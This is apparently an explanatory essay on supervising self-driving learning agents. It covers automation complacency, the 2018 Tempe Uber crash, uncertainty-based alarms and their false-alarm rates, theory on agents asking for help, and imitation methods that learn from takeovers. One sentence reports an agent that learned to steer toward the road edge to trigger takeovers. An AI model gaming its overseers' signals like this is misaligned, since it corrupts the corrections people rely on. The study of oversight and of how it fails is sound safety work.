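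On narrow roads, the car must go slower because the kerb is closer. A car 1 metre from the kerb and veering towards it at 5 degrees travels about 11.5 metres before touching it. If the supervisor needs 1 second to react and the steering needs another half-second to take effect, the car must do no more than about 27 km/h to avoid the kerb. A wider lane or a flat verge gives the supervisor more time, so early training routes should have plenty of room at the sides, long views and few pedestrians.

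For safety, the engineer should choose the order of training layouts by how much time each leaves the supervisor to take over, as well as by how hard it is for the agent. A small roundabout at 20 km/h should usually come before a fast road over hills. The roundabout may confuse the agent far more than an open country road, but the supervisor can stop the car almost immediately. On the fast road, the agent may drive without trouble for months and then make an error that nobody can correct.

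Training at low speed has drawbacks too. An agent that has practised only at 30 km/h hasn't learned the stopping distances and gaps it needs at 60 km/h, so it needs close supervision again each time its speed is raised. A car that drives or stops in a way other drivers don't expect may also get hit. Dixit and colleagues list twelve crashes involving test cars in California between October 2014 and February 2016. Seven were rear-end collisions, none of them the test car's fault. Slow training should therefore take place on roads where other traffic is also slow.

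### Why watching a good driver is hard

A supervisor's attention tends to fade as the agent improves. When the car goes from making a mistake every few minutes to making one every few weeks, a supervisor who checks the road almost always finds nothing wrong, and looking away rarely has consequences.

Towards the end of the period that Dixit and colleagues studied, Google's cars had about 0.18 disengagements per 1,000 miles, or about one every 5,600 miles. At an average of 25 mph, a supervisor who spent four hours a shift at the wheel would go more than 50 shifts between disengagements. When disengagements are this rare, the supervisor has little to label and very little reason to stay alert.

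Psychologists call it automation complacency when people monitor an automated system less well than they should because it seldom fails. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) summarises studies that found complacency in simulated industrial plants, air traffic control and aviation. People are also worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail. The Board had already linked two crashes of partly automated cars, in 2016 and 2018, to inattention and overreliance on the automation.

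The evidence from trained test drivers supports the same conclusion but is much weaker. Dixit and colleagues found that reaction times rose as a company's cars covered more miles, with correlations of 0.12 for Mercedes-Benz and 0.16 for Google. They attribute this to growing trust, but such small correlations explain only 1 to 3 per cent of the variation, and the miles are totals for each company rather than for each driver. New staff or a change in the kinds of failure could also have raised reaction times.

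They also found that test drivers took over more often on their own initiative in months when the cars handed back control more often. They again suggest trust as the reason, since drivers become wary of a car that has just failed. Harder routes in some months could also explain why both kinds of takeover increased. If trust is the reason, supervisors will also take over less often from an agent that has behaved well for months, even in situations where a takeover is still needed.

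### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving system, had one operator behind the wheel. It had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h).

The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the classification changed, it discarded its record of her earlier positions. It also had no way to predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. It calculated that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact.

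Even then the car did not brake. Uber had programmed the system to wait one second before any hard braking, in case the alarm was false and to give the operator time to take over. After that second, the system could no longer avoid the crash, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard if that would only reduce the impact. Because the Volvo's radar could interfere with the test system, Uber had also switched off the car's own emergency braking, which left the operator as the only protection.

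The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. According to the NTSB, she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

The NTSB estimates that an attentive supervisor would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking. The lower figure is measured from when the car came out of a bend, 3.9 seconds and 74 metres before impact, and seems to exclude the 2.1 seconds needed for a full stop. Subtracting all 2.1 seconds understates the time available to react, because a car covers less ground while braking than it would at constant speed. At the braking rate police considered possible there, a stop from 44 mph takes about 21 metres, which leaves roughly 2.7 seconds to react. A supervisor who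 needed 2.5 seconds would have braked too late by the first calculation but just in time by the second.

The car may not have needed to come to a full stop. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk with the car's own emergency braking switched on. The brakes came on 1.4 seconds before impact, and in 17 versions the car slowed enough for her to get clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but they suggest that late braking can still prevent a collision or make it less severe, whether a person or a program does it.

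Critics of human supervision should be careful with this case, because watching television is a deliberate breach of the rules, not an honest lapse in attention. The NTSB blames both the operator's phone use and Uber, and treats her long distraction as a typical effect of complacency. The problem also seems to have gone beyond one person. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy, even though it rarely reviewed its in-car videos and usually did so only after someone had reported a possible breach. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine.

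The operator had completed three weeks of training, had driven this route 73 times in autonomous mode, and had received a performance award a few months earlier. Uber's test cars had covered the route about 50,000 times. People with that kind of experience learn to expect that the car can manage, but a supervisor must not assume this.

### When the car injures its supervisor

Supervisors are also at risk. In 2026, TechCrunch reported on injury records that Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had filed with OSHA, the American workplace-safety regulator. According to SlashGear's summary, *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, TechCrunch found at least 24 injuries in 2024 and 2025, mostly from sudden braking and swerving. A rapidly turning steering wheel bent one Waymo driver's hand. Another Waymo driver was off work for 175 days after the car braked hard for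 children in its path.

Zoox drivers told TechCrunch that their cars were still braking too hard in July 2026, sometimes for objects that were not there. One employee said the whole system occasionally shut down and stopped the car abruptly, even at high speed. A supervisor can do little about this because the jolt comes before anyone can react.

The injury records are not enough for a fair estimate of the risk to test drivers. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* notes that the data are incomplete because OSHA's reporting rules are narrow. Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* reports that injuries rose considerably as the companies expanded and drove more test miles, so the increase does not show that each mile became more dangerous.

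Phantom braking helps explain why Uber built in its one-second delay. A car that brakes hard for every doubtful object hurts the people inside and may cause a crash behind it. But waiting for confirmation uses up time the supervisor needs, so engineers who add such a delay should subtract it from the time they allow the supervisor and lower the speed to compensate. At Tempe, the delay took up most of the 1.2 seconds between when the system recognized the emergency and the impact.

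### How supervisors should work

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with stricter rules, which cover most of what a supervised training programme needs. The NTSB said some of the changes began to address the failures behind the crash. Nobody has measured how much each change helps, so the case for them is based on the crash, research into attention, and calculations.

Lowering the speed is the best-supported change. Uber reduced its maximum from 45 to 25 mph (72 to 40 km/h) and tested on a one-mile loop. With a reaction time of 2.5 seconds and braking at 7 metres per second squared, the lower speed cuts the stopping distance from 79 to 37 metres. *What Happens When Autonomous Vehicle Technology Fails?* also suggests limiting speed where a human is the back-up. Uber also left the Volvo's emergency braking on, which protects people in the last second before a collision, when the supervisor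 can no longer react in time.

Supervisors can act sooner if they hold their hands just above the wheel and a foot above the brake. This position may be one reason test drivers take over faster than people in experiments, though the two groups also differ in training and alertness. Uber had required it before the crash, but the operator ignored the rule, so compliance needs to be checked. Keeping hands near a motorised wheel also carries a risk, as the Waymo driver's injury shows. Supervisors should practise placing their hands where a sudden turn can't trap them, and they need a pedal or button that disengages the system without fighting the steering.

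A second observer is a sensible precaution, particularly on a new layout. Uber used two people per car until autumn 2017, when it removed the second person, partly so that it could run more cars, and gave the driver a tablet for logging events. The NTSB concluded that this increased the driver's workload and removed a safeguard. Fortune (2019) reports that Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, used two people. An observer helps mainly by taking notes, so that the driver doesn't have to look away from the road, and by making it harder for the driver to watch television. But they are too slow to help in the last second, because the driver has to hear a warning and then react to it.

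Attention monitoring can catch long glances away from the road. After the crash, Uber installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver has looked away for several seconds and sends a report to a manager. If the Tempe operator's car had sounded a chime 3 seconds into her last glance, she would have had about 3 seconds to respond. If she had looked away only 3 seconds before the danger, the chime would have come too late. These cameras probably help most by changing drivers' habits, provided someone reads the reports. They track only where a supervisor is looking, so they can miss one who looks straight at a pedestrian while thinking about something else.

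The evidence for any particular shift length is thin. Uber reduced its limit from 10 hours of driving, with a break after at most 4.5, to 4 hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a compulsory break after 2. Citing earlier work, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021) describe long supervision of a learning agent as exhausting in *Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*. But the NTSB ruled out fatigue as a factor in the Tempe crash, which happened about two and a half hours into the operator's shift, when she had spent only about 45 minutes driving. Short shifts reduce tiredness but do much less to prevent complacency. Having two observers swap seats at each break would at least vary the task.

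Before each drive, the supervisor should also get a short brief on the route's difficult spots and the agent's known weaknesses. Uber's operators often met people crossing outside crosswalks and had practised for it with motorised dummies, but the software could not predict such crossings. A useful brief would include this weakness and an instruction for handling it, such as covering the brake whenever someone stands near the kerb. For a hill crest, it would name a landmark by which the car must be down to a set speed. It should also list any software changes since the last drive, because the Waymo cars that passed school buses had started doing so after an update. No study here tests such briefings, and the Tempe operator looked away from the road despite knowing the route.

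Selecting supervisors carefully might help, but the evidence doesn't yet justify a hiring test. *Highly automated driving* found that working memory was the best predictor of a successful takeover, followed by hand-eye coordination and driving experience. Surprisingly, people who were better at suppressing impulses had a higher risk of collision. In *What Happens When Autonomous Vehicle Technology Fails?*, drivers aged 55 and over performed best. Both studies tested how people respond when automation hands back control, which is only part of a supervisor's job.

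### What an early takeover costs

When a supervisor takes over early, nobody learns what the agent would have done. For example, if the supervisor brakes 66 metres before a crest and the road beyond is empty, the agent might have slowed down by itself, but there is no way to know. The engineer can't tell whether the takeover prevented a crash or interrupted good driving. The agent also gets no practice in recovering from its own error.

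Simulation can partly show what would have happened if a supervisor had not taken over. Google reported and simulated 69 occasions on which its test drivers took over because safe operation required it. According to Dixit and colleagues, 13 would have ended in a collision. The other 56 mattered for reasons such as the car misreading traffic lights or failing to give way to pedestrians. The share that prevented a collision would be lower among all takeovers, since Google left out those it considered unnecessary for safety. The results also depend on how well the simulator predicts other drivers, who might have braked or swerved.

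A takeover can also be dangerous. In three of the twelve Californian crashes, the test driver had switched off the autonomous mode moments before the crash. The records don't show whether the takeover contributed to the crash, came too late to prevent it, or made no difference.

The supervisor should take over early when a late correction could fail to prevent a catastrophe, such as when a pedestrian may be in the way. Many of these takeovers will look unnecessary afterwards, and they prevent engineers from seeing whether the agent would have recovered. But even if it would have recovered 99 times out of 100, that information does not justify the risk to the pedestrian, and engineers can get much of it by recreating the scene in simulation or on a closed track with a dummy. When waiting risks only a scraped wheel or an uncomfortable stop, the supervisor can reasonably wait longer to see what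 the agent can do.

The supervisor can make those takeovers more useful by recording the reason for each one. The engineer needs to respond differently to "too fast for the visible road" than to "about to hit the kerb", and can't reliably tell from the car's log whether the supervisor predicted an error or saw one. Supervisors will also sometimes take over late, and the engineer then has to correct the data so that the agent doesn't treat the last moments before the takeover as good driving.

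Driving slowly also lets a supervisor safely wait longer before taking over. When the car drifts towards the kerb at 20 km/h, a supervisor who reacts in 1 second can give the agent about half a second to correct itself and still have half a second for the steering to take effect. At 50 km/h, the supervisor has no time to wait. Slow practice therefore shows more of what the agent can do, although recovering at 20 km/h does not prove that it would recover at 50 km/h.

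## Alarms that call the supervisor

Watching a car that rarely makes mistakes is hard, so an alarm that calls the supervisor when needed would help. Such an alarm computes a number from the agent's networks and sounds when that number passes a threshold. If it worked well enough, the supervisor could rest between calls. But it must sound early enough for a person to act, and it depends on the same kind of learned estimates that fail on unfamiliar roads.

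### Who decides when to step in

In human-gated supervision, the person watches all the time and takes over whenever they think it necessary. The person only has to be ready to take over in agent-gated supervision, because the software triggers the handover.

Human gating requires the supervisor to watch constantly and predict well what the agent will do next. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues, 2026) points out that people can't fully observe an agent's intentions and may override an action that would have made the situation safe again. Prediction is hardest on an unfamiliar layout, where the supervisor hasn't yet seen how the agent behaves. For example, a car slowing at its first roundabout may be about to give way, or it may be slowing only for the bend before pulling out.

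Agent gating lets the supervisor watch less, but a supervisor who has looked away takes longer to work out what is happening and respond. On an unfamiliar layout, the alarm may sound constantly because everything is new, or stay silent because the agent treats a roundabout as an ordinary crossroads.

Imitation learning methods have let either the human or the system decide when the human takes over. HG-DAgger (2018) left the decision to the human. SafeDAgger (2016) trained a second network to predict when the agent's action would differ too much from the expert's, and gave the expert control in those cases. EnsembleDAgger (2018) let the agent drive only if its action was close to the expert's and several networks agreed with one another. ThriftyDAgger (2021) called the supervisor when a situation was novel or the agent seemed unlikely to complete its task, with thresholds set to suit the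 number of calls the supervisor could handle.

Newer systems can combine the two. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) trains a robot arm with a scheduler that learns when to let the arm continue and when to start one of two automatic corrections. A person can still override the system. Across five tasks, people intervened at a rate of 0.77 per cent, compared with 54 per cent under a method that left every decision to the operator, and average success rose from 84 to 90 per cent. But someone still has to be present to use the override, so fewer interventions don't necessarily mean less watching. A robot arm can also try again after missing a USB socket, whereas a car may not get a second chance after a driving error.

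### Disagreement as a warning

Many alarms rely on disagreement within an ensemble of separately trained networks. The networks give similar answers where training data were plentiful, because the data largely determine the answer, but differ more where data were scarce and chance plays a larger part.

In 2019, Kenton and colleagues based an alarm on this scatter, using the five agents they had trained on CoinRun. Each agent has a network that estimates the value of the current situation. The alarm signal is U = αμ + βσ, where μ is the mean of the five estimates, σ is their standard deviation, and α and β are weights. With a negative α and a positive β, U rises when the estimates fall or spread further apart.

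In an invented example, five networks value a familiar junction at 0.80, 0.82, 0.79, 0.81 and 0.78, with a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of about 0.01. At the agent's first roundabout they give 0.90, 0.30, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.85, with a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.22. If α = −1 and β = 1, U is −0.79 at the junction and −0.43 at the roundabout, so a threshold of −0.6 would call the supervisor only at the roundabout. Of the 0.36 rise in U, 0.15 comes from the lower mean and 0.21 from the greater disagreement between the networks.

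Kenton and colleagues ran their agents once on each of 1,000 unseen levels and tested how well U predicted a fall into lava one step or ten steps later. With 10 training levels and a one-step warning, U predicted falls better when it included the spread σ than when it used the mean alone. Ten steps ahead, prediction was much harder and the spread helped less. The spread also helped less when the agents had trained on 25 levels, perhaps because the networks' estimates then differed less.

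The alarm was most accurate just before the danger, when there was least time to act. One step before the lava, the CoinRun character is already in mid-air. A car that makes 20 decisions a second has a similar problem, since ten steps last only half a second and even a ready supervisor needs about one second to respond. Game steps don't correspond to car steps, though, and in the driving tests by Filos and colleagues, disagreement gave useful warning four seconds before a crash.

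### "Fear" and a movable threshold

Hu, Huang and colleagues proposed an alarm called SAGE in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (August 2026). SAGE simulates the next few steps using an ensemble of networks as its world model. Given a state and a proposed action, each network predicts the next state and the chance of a safety violation, such as a collision, along with a standard deviation for its prediction.

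The method combines these into a signal called fear, F = βĉ + (1 − β)σ̂, where ĉ is the predicted chance of a violation, σ̂ is the networks' average uncertainty, scaled to be comparable to ĉ, and β is a weight between 0 and 1. The expert takes over when F exceeds a threshold τ and keeps control for a short period so that it doesn't switch rapidly back and forth.

The threshold depends on a second signal, "curiosity", which is the distance between the state the model predicted and the one that followed. The formula is τ = τ_max − ρ(C)(τ_max − τ_min), where ρ(C) expresses curiosity C relative to its recent average. When the model keeps predicting poorly, the threshold falls and the agent hands over sooner. For example, if the threshold can range from 0.2 to 0.6, the predicted chance of a violation is 0.3, the uncertainty is 0.5 and β is 0.5, then fear is 0.4. The agent keeps driving on a familiar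 road with ρ = 0.25, where the threshold is 0.5, but the expert takes over on an unfamiliar road with ρ = 0.75, where the threshold is 0.3.

Hu and colleagues tested this in three simulated settings. In the first, the agent practised for 1,000 episodes on one long route, then switched to another with different road geometry and traffic, including buses and emergency vehicles. Fear and takeovers rose immediately after the switch, then declined as the agent adapted. Success fell much less than for two methods without these takeovers. The alarm therefore responded to a new route, at least when the roads and the traffic changed together.

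The second setting used 400 scenes from Waymo's recordings for training and 100 for testing. On the test scenes, agents trained with SAGE collided in 8.8 per cent of cases, compared with 21.2 per cent for a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. When software made the surrounding cars behave more dangerously, the rates rose to 13.2 and 43.8 per cent. These rates appear to describe agents driving without takeovers. If so, the agents learned from the takeovers, but the rates don't measure how many alarms were justified. In the third setting, a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked truck in CARLA, and the SAGE agent learned to respond more safely and smoothly than an ordinary agent.

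The expert was a program in all three settings. On the new route, it was a policy that had already trained there. In the pedestrian test, it had learned from human demonstrations and corrections, but it could still act at once. The takeover rule does not allow for the second or more that a person would need to react.

Hu and colleagues also tested a small wheeled robot on four indoor courses. It completed all 80 runs, compared with 70 for a robot trained with the human-gated HG-DAgger. The methods also learn differently from takeovers, so the results don't isolate the effect of who decides when the human takes over. The robot averaged less than half a metre per second, a speed at which stopping abruptly is rarely dangerous.

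The uncertainty σ̂ is the average of the networks' uncertainty estimates for their own predictions, and it doesn't include disagreement between the predictions. If five networks each predict a different outcome with low uncertainty on an unfamiliar road, σ̂ will still be low. Curiosity can be computed only after a surprise has happened. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that fear may be miscalibrated when sensors are badly degraded or a scene is highly atypical, which can make takeovers late or unnecessary.

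### Asking for advice at junctions

Abouelazm and colleagues' method, published in May 2026, separates two sources of uncertainty. One is lack of experience, which more practice can reduce. The other is the situation itself, such as a junction where a building hides oncoming cars, which remains uncertain however much the agent practices.

The agent predicts a range of possible returns for each action, not just an average. Its network has several output branches, each trained on a different part of the data. To measure lack of experience, the method averages each branch's worst predicted outcomes for each action and calculates how much these averages vary between branches. To measure the risk in the situation, it calculates how widely the worst outcomes of the agent's chosen action are spread. The agent asks for advice when either number exceeds a set percentile of its recent values.

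The experiments used junctions without traffic lights in CARLA. The agent received a camera image and a laser scan and chose only the acceleration, while a separate controller steered. The expert was CARLA's Traffic Manager, a rule-based program with access to the exact state of all traffic. After training, the agent drove without advice at one T-junction and two four-way junctions that it had never encountered. The table gives its success rates under different limits on the share of training in which it could receive advice. Traffic density is the number of cars as a share of the maximum.

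| Advice limit | Success at density 0.75 | Success at density 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| 25% | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| 75% | 0.64 | 0.47 |

A moderate amount of advice helped, but an agent that could ask for too much did worse than one with none. The results above come from an agent that followed the expert for five steps at a time and then had to drive alone for five. When it followed the expert for one step and then drove alone for one, it did no better than without advice, perhaps because a single corrected step doesn't show the agent a complete manoeuvre. Each setting had only three training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Even the best agent failed about a quarter of the time at the lower density and two-fifths of the time at the higher one.

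The scheme is a sensible way to speed up learning in a simulator, but it has two weaknesses as an alarm for a real car. First, a percentile threshold mostly controls how often the agent calls for help, whatever the level of danger. If uncertainty is high throughout a new town, the recent values all rise, and so does the threshold. Second, the agent can't call for help during the five steps after advice ends, which would be unacceptable on a road.

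Abouelazm and colleagues also tried an alarm that doesn't need an expert. When the situation looked riskier than 90 per cent of those in a separate set of drives, the car slowed to a stop. This raised the success rate at the lower density from 0.74 to 0.76. The software doesn't have to wait for a person, but the car needs somewhere safe to stop.

### Eighteen false alarms an hour

Because dangerous moments are rare, even a fairly accurate alarm is wrong most of the time. Suppose one in 1,000 10-second windows of driving is dangerous, and an alarm sounds in 90 per cent of dangerous windows and 5 per cent of safe ones. In a million windows, it sounds in 900 of the 1,000 dangerous ones and 49,950 of the 999,000 safe ones. Only 900 of its 50,850 alarms, or 1.8 per cent, are right.

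An hour contains 360 windows, so the supervisor hears about 18 false alarms an hour and a justified one roughly every three hours. The alarm misses a dangerous window about once every 28 hours. False alarms may cluster, which would mean fewer separate interruptions, but the supervisor would still learn that an alarm almost never means danger. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that false positives can train operators to disregard alerts.

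The problem gets worse as the agent improves. If only one window in 100,000 is dangerous, the supervisor still hears 18 false alarms an hour, but a justified one only about once in 300 hours. In the original example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.09 per cent for half of the alarms to be justified, assuming the alarm still caught the same share of dangers.

Common test scores can hide a high proportion of false alarms. Kenton and colleagues judged their alarm by its ROC curve, which plots the share of catastrophes caught against the share of safe moments wrongly flagged. Neither share depends on how rare catastrophes are, but precision, the share of alarms that are right, does. A good curve therefore doesn't mean that most alarms will be right. In the 2026 study that warns about disregarded alerts, one version of the detector did significantly better on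 a score that includes precision, while the ROC scores showed no significant difference. Anyone choosing an alarm needs to know how many false alarms per hour to expect on the roads where it will be used.

Ignoring brief signals can reduce false alarms. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a robot alarm that looks for several unfamiliar observations in a row and combines this with uncertainty about the robot's next action. It needs only a few successful runs for calibration and no examples of failure, which would suit driving, where failures are rare and dangerous to collect. But each extra observation the alarm waits for leaves the supervisor less time to respond.

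Often, a better remedy is for the car to ease off the accelerator when a signal is weak and call the supervisor only when it is strong. Slowing down gives the supervisor more time if the danger is real and does little harm if it isn't, provided the car doesn't brake so sharply that the driver behind runs into it.

Alarms can be more useful on an unfamiliar layout because danger is more common there. If one window in 20 is dangerous at the agent's first roundabouts and the alarm's performance is unchanged, nearly half of its alarms are right. But an unfamiliar layout is also likely to cause more false alarms. If the alarm sounds in 40 per cent of the safe windows there, only about one alarm in ten is right. Engineers need to measure on held-out layouts both how common danger is and how often the alarm sounds in safe windows.

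### What theory promises an agent that asks

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives a mathematical answer to whether an agent could in principle learn to avoid catastrophes by asking for help, and then ask less and less. At each step, the agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what they would do. The agent's score for the step is its probability of avoiding catastrophe, assuming none has happened yet. Multiplying these probabilities gives its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout the whole period.

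Multiplying the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step sets a strict standard. An agent that avoids catastrophe with probability 0.9999 at every step has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through 10,000 steps, or about eight minutes of driving at 20 steps a second. Regret is the mentor's chance of getting through all the steps minus the agent's. As the number of steps T grows, the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor for help should approach zero.

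The first result covers mentors whose behaviour can be arbitrarily complicated. In the worst case, an agent that asks such a mentor for help on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, where knowing the right action in one doesn't help with the others. The agent never asks in most sections, so it has to guess there. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but over enough steps a catastrophe becomes almost certain.

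The positive result needs two main assumptions. The first, local generalisation, is that an action the mentor takes in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Formally, using the mentor's action from situation x′ in situation x changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between x and x′, for some fixed L. The second is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known family of policies simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless.

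The algorithm keeps a set of candidate policies and gives more weight to those that match the mentor's answers. Before taking an action, it looks for the most similar past situation in which it asked and the mentor chose that action. If that situation is too different from the current one, it asks the mentor. Reweighting the policies keeps wrong actions rare, and the similarity check ensures that each is only slightly dangerous. Together they bring the regret and the share of situations in which the algorithm asks for help towards zero.

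*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that must also earn reward where some mistakes are permanent. Its limit on the number of questions grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of values needed to describe a situation. Plaut and colleagues concede that this is "only barely sublinear" when n is large.

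The driving agent in Hu and colleagues' route test received 29 numbers, so n is 29 and the exponent is 59/60. Ignoring constants, the upper limit on the share of steps at which the agent asks a question is then T^(−1/60). After a billion steps, or about 19 months of non-stop driving at 20 steps a second, the limit is still 71 per cent. With n = 2, it would be about 3 per cent. A real agent might ask far less often than the limit allows, but the theory doesn't guarantee it. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting from recorded data could help considerably, because their agent begins with no knowledge.

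Several of the assumptions also fail on the road. The algorithm has to measure the distance between situations perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has. The 2025 theory assumes that the agent observes everything relevant, but a parked bus can hide a pedestrian. Local generalisation depends on how the system describes the scene. Two junctions that differ only in one small sign may require opposite actions, so the description has to place them far apart.

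In the theory, the mentor answers before the agent has to act, but a real car keeps moving while the supervisor thinks. The theory also guarantees only that the agent will eventually be almost as safe as its mentor. In Austin, a Waymo car asked a remote assistant about a school bus, as this approach recommends, and passed the bus because the assistant gave the wrong answer.

### When the alarm stays silent

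The most serious objection to agent-gated supervision is that an agent may be confidently wrong in the places it has learned least about. If every network in an ensemble had learned at crossroads to give way only to cars in a side street, they would all predict at a roundabout that pulling out is safe, and an alarm triggered by disagreement between them would not go off.

An alarm can instead check whether the scene itself is unfamiliar. The 2025 robot alarm does this with two networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other is trained to copy its output on familiar observations. The copy tends to be poor on a new kind of observation, so the alarm uses the mismatch as its signal. It might detect the roundabout even though all the value estimates agree. But both networks take the robot policy's encoding of the scene as input. If a driving policy has learned to ignore the feature that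 makes roundabouts different, the alarm could miss the roundabout too. It may also react to harmless novelty, such as an unusual building.

Some dangers, such as reduced tyre grip, don't change the scene. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes software that can detect them by comparing observed behaviour with learned behaviour. Like the filter that checks a world model's predictions, the software may warn too late.

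The objection shows that the alarm alone isn't enough on an unfamiliar layout. Alarms are still useful, because the networks often disagree before an error, and a warning that catches some dangers helps a supervisor who is already watching. The harm comes when the supervisor assumes that the agent is driving safely because the alarm is silent.

Engineers can also set alarms that don't depend on the agent's confidence in itself. For example, if the training record shows that the agent has never driven a roundabout, a rule can use a map to alert the supervisor 200 metres before the next one, which gives about 14 seconds' notice at 50 km/h. The rule won't warn of a flood or a police officer directing traffic, because the map doesn't show them.

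For dangers that no map shows, the engineer has to test the alarm on kinds of novelty that were not used to design it. The 2026 study of alarms recommends this because researchers can otherwise tune a detector to the published examples. For example, an engineer who tuned an alarm on roundabouts and hills could test it on roadworks and wet surfaces, and count separately the missed dangers, the false alarms and the warnings that came too late for a person to act.

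## How the agent learns from a takeover

A takeover makes the next drive safer only if training on the correction improves the agent's policy. The simplest method trains the agent to copy what the supervisor did, and later methods also use what the supervisor rejected. Several versions have failed, including one in which the agent learned to steer toward the edge of the road to trigger a takeover.

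### What a takeover records

Suppose the agent drifts towards the kerb and the supervisor steers the car back. The agent's network keeps proposing actions while the supervisor drives, so at each step the car can log the state s, the agent's proposed action a_n, and the supervisor's action a_h. A three-second takeover at 10 steps a second produces 30 such records. The log also contains the driving before the takeover, when the supervisor was watching but did not intervene.

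The supervisor's action during a takeover shows one good way to handle the situation, though there may be others. The agent's action that the supervisor overrode was probably worse, but the log doesn't record whether it was dangerous, clumsy or merely unexpected. Driving without a takeover makes up most of the data and suggests that the supervisor found the agent's actions acceptable.

The log is least reliable in the last second before the takeover. If the supervisor needs 1 second to react, the log records about 10 steps of bad driving as accepted. The agent may also have started to correct itself by the time the supervisor takes the wheel, and the log then marks a good action as rejected.

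### Copying the corrections

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which most later methods build on. An expert first drives, and a policy learns to copy the recordings. Then the policy drives, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action they would have taken. The engineer adds these labelled states to all the earlier data, retrains the policy and repeats the process. The data gradually include more of the states that the policy's own mistakes lead to, such as being too close to the outer kerb in a bend.

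Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a kart-racing game, on a track the kart could fall off, with a person supplying the correct steering. Training on more laps of expert driving did not reduce falls, because the laps were much alike and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, which added about 1,000 labelled steps per round, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never after 15. The researchers trained and tested on the same track, so the result applies to recovering from errors, not to driving on unfamiliar layouts.

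DAgger's mathematical guarantee is strongest for errors that a supervisor could still correct. Over T steps, the policy's expected damage exceeds the expert's by at most about u × T × e, where e is the policy's error rate in the states it visits itself and u is the most damage that one wrong action can add if the expert drives from then on. If an expert could always recover quickly, u is small and the limit grows only in proportion to T. But if one wrong action can lead to a crash that no driver could prevent, u may be as large as T, and the limit is no better than the one for plain copying.

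DAgger is awkward for a human driver, who has to supply steering while the agent controls the car. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that this can reduce safety. It is also likely to make the labels worse, because the car seems to respond late to the person's movements. In HG-DAgger, the supervisor takes full control, and the policy learns to copy what the supervisor then does. This method did better than DAgger and plain imitation in simulated and real driving. Kelly and colleagues also use the training to set a threshold on the policy's uncertainty, which helps predict where the finished policy will drive well.

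HG-DAgger does not use the rejected actions or the agent's driving without intervention. It also works less well when corrections are rare. If 100 of 10,000 training steps show a rescue and the software samples all steps evenly, the rescue makes up 1 per cent of the policy's training. Intervention-weighted regression (IWR), which Ajay Mandlekar and colleagues proposed in 2020 for remotely operated robots, also copies actions but gives the human corrections more weight. If corrections made up half of each batch in this example, each rescue step would count about 99 times as much as an ordinary one.

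The weighting seems to matter. In a 2022 test in the MetaDrive simulator, policies first copied 30,000 steps of human driving and then learned from takeovers in four rounds of 5,000 steps. IWR reached its destination in 64 per cent of test drives and HG-DAgger in 4 per cent. But the 4 per cent figure is weak evidence against HG-DAgger, because the researchers ran each method only once and HG-DAgger succeeded in 61 per cent of drives in a later comparison where a trained program replaced the human.

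### Learning which action is better

A policy that copies the supervisor's corrections doesn't specifically learn to avoid the actions the supervisor rejected. It also treats each step separately, so it doesn't learn that a small mistake now may force a takeover later. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) addresses both problems with HACO, a reinforcement learning method that uses the supervisor's interventions in place of a programmed reward.

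HACO starts from the fact that the car's driving during training is a mixture of the agent's and the supervisor's. If π_n is the agent's policy, π_h the human's and π_b the mixture, then

π_b(a|s) = π_n(a|s)(1 − I(s, a)) + π_h(a|s)G(s).

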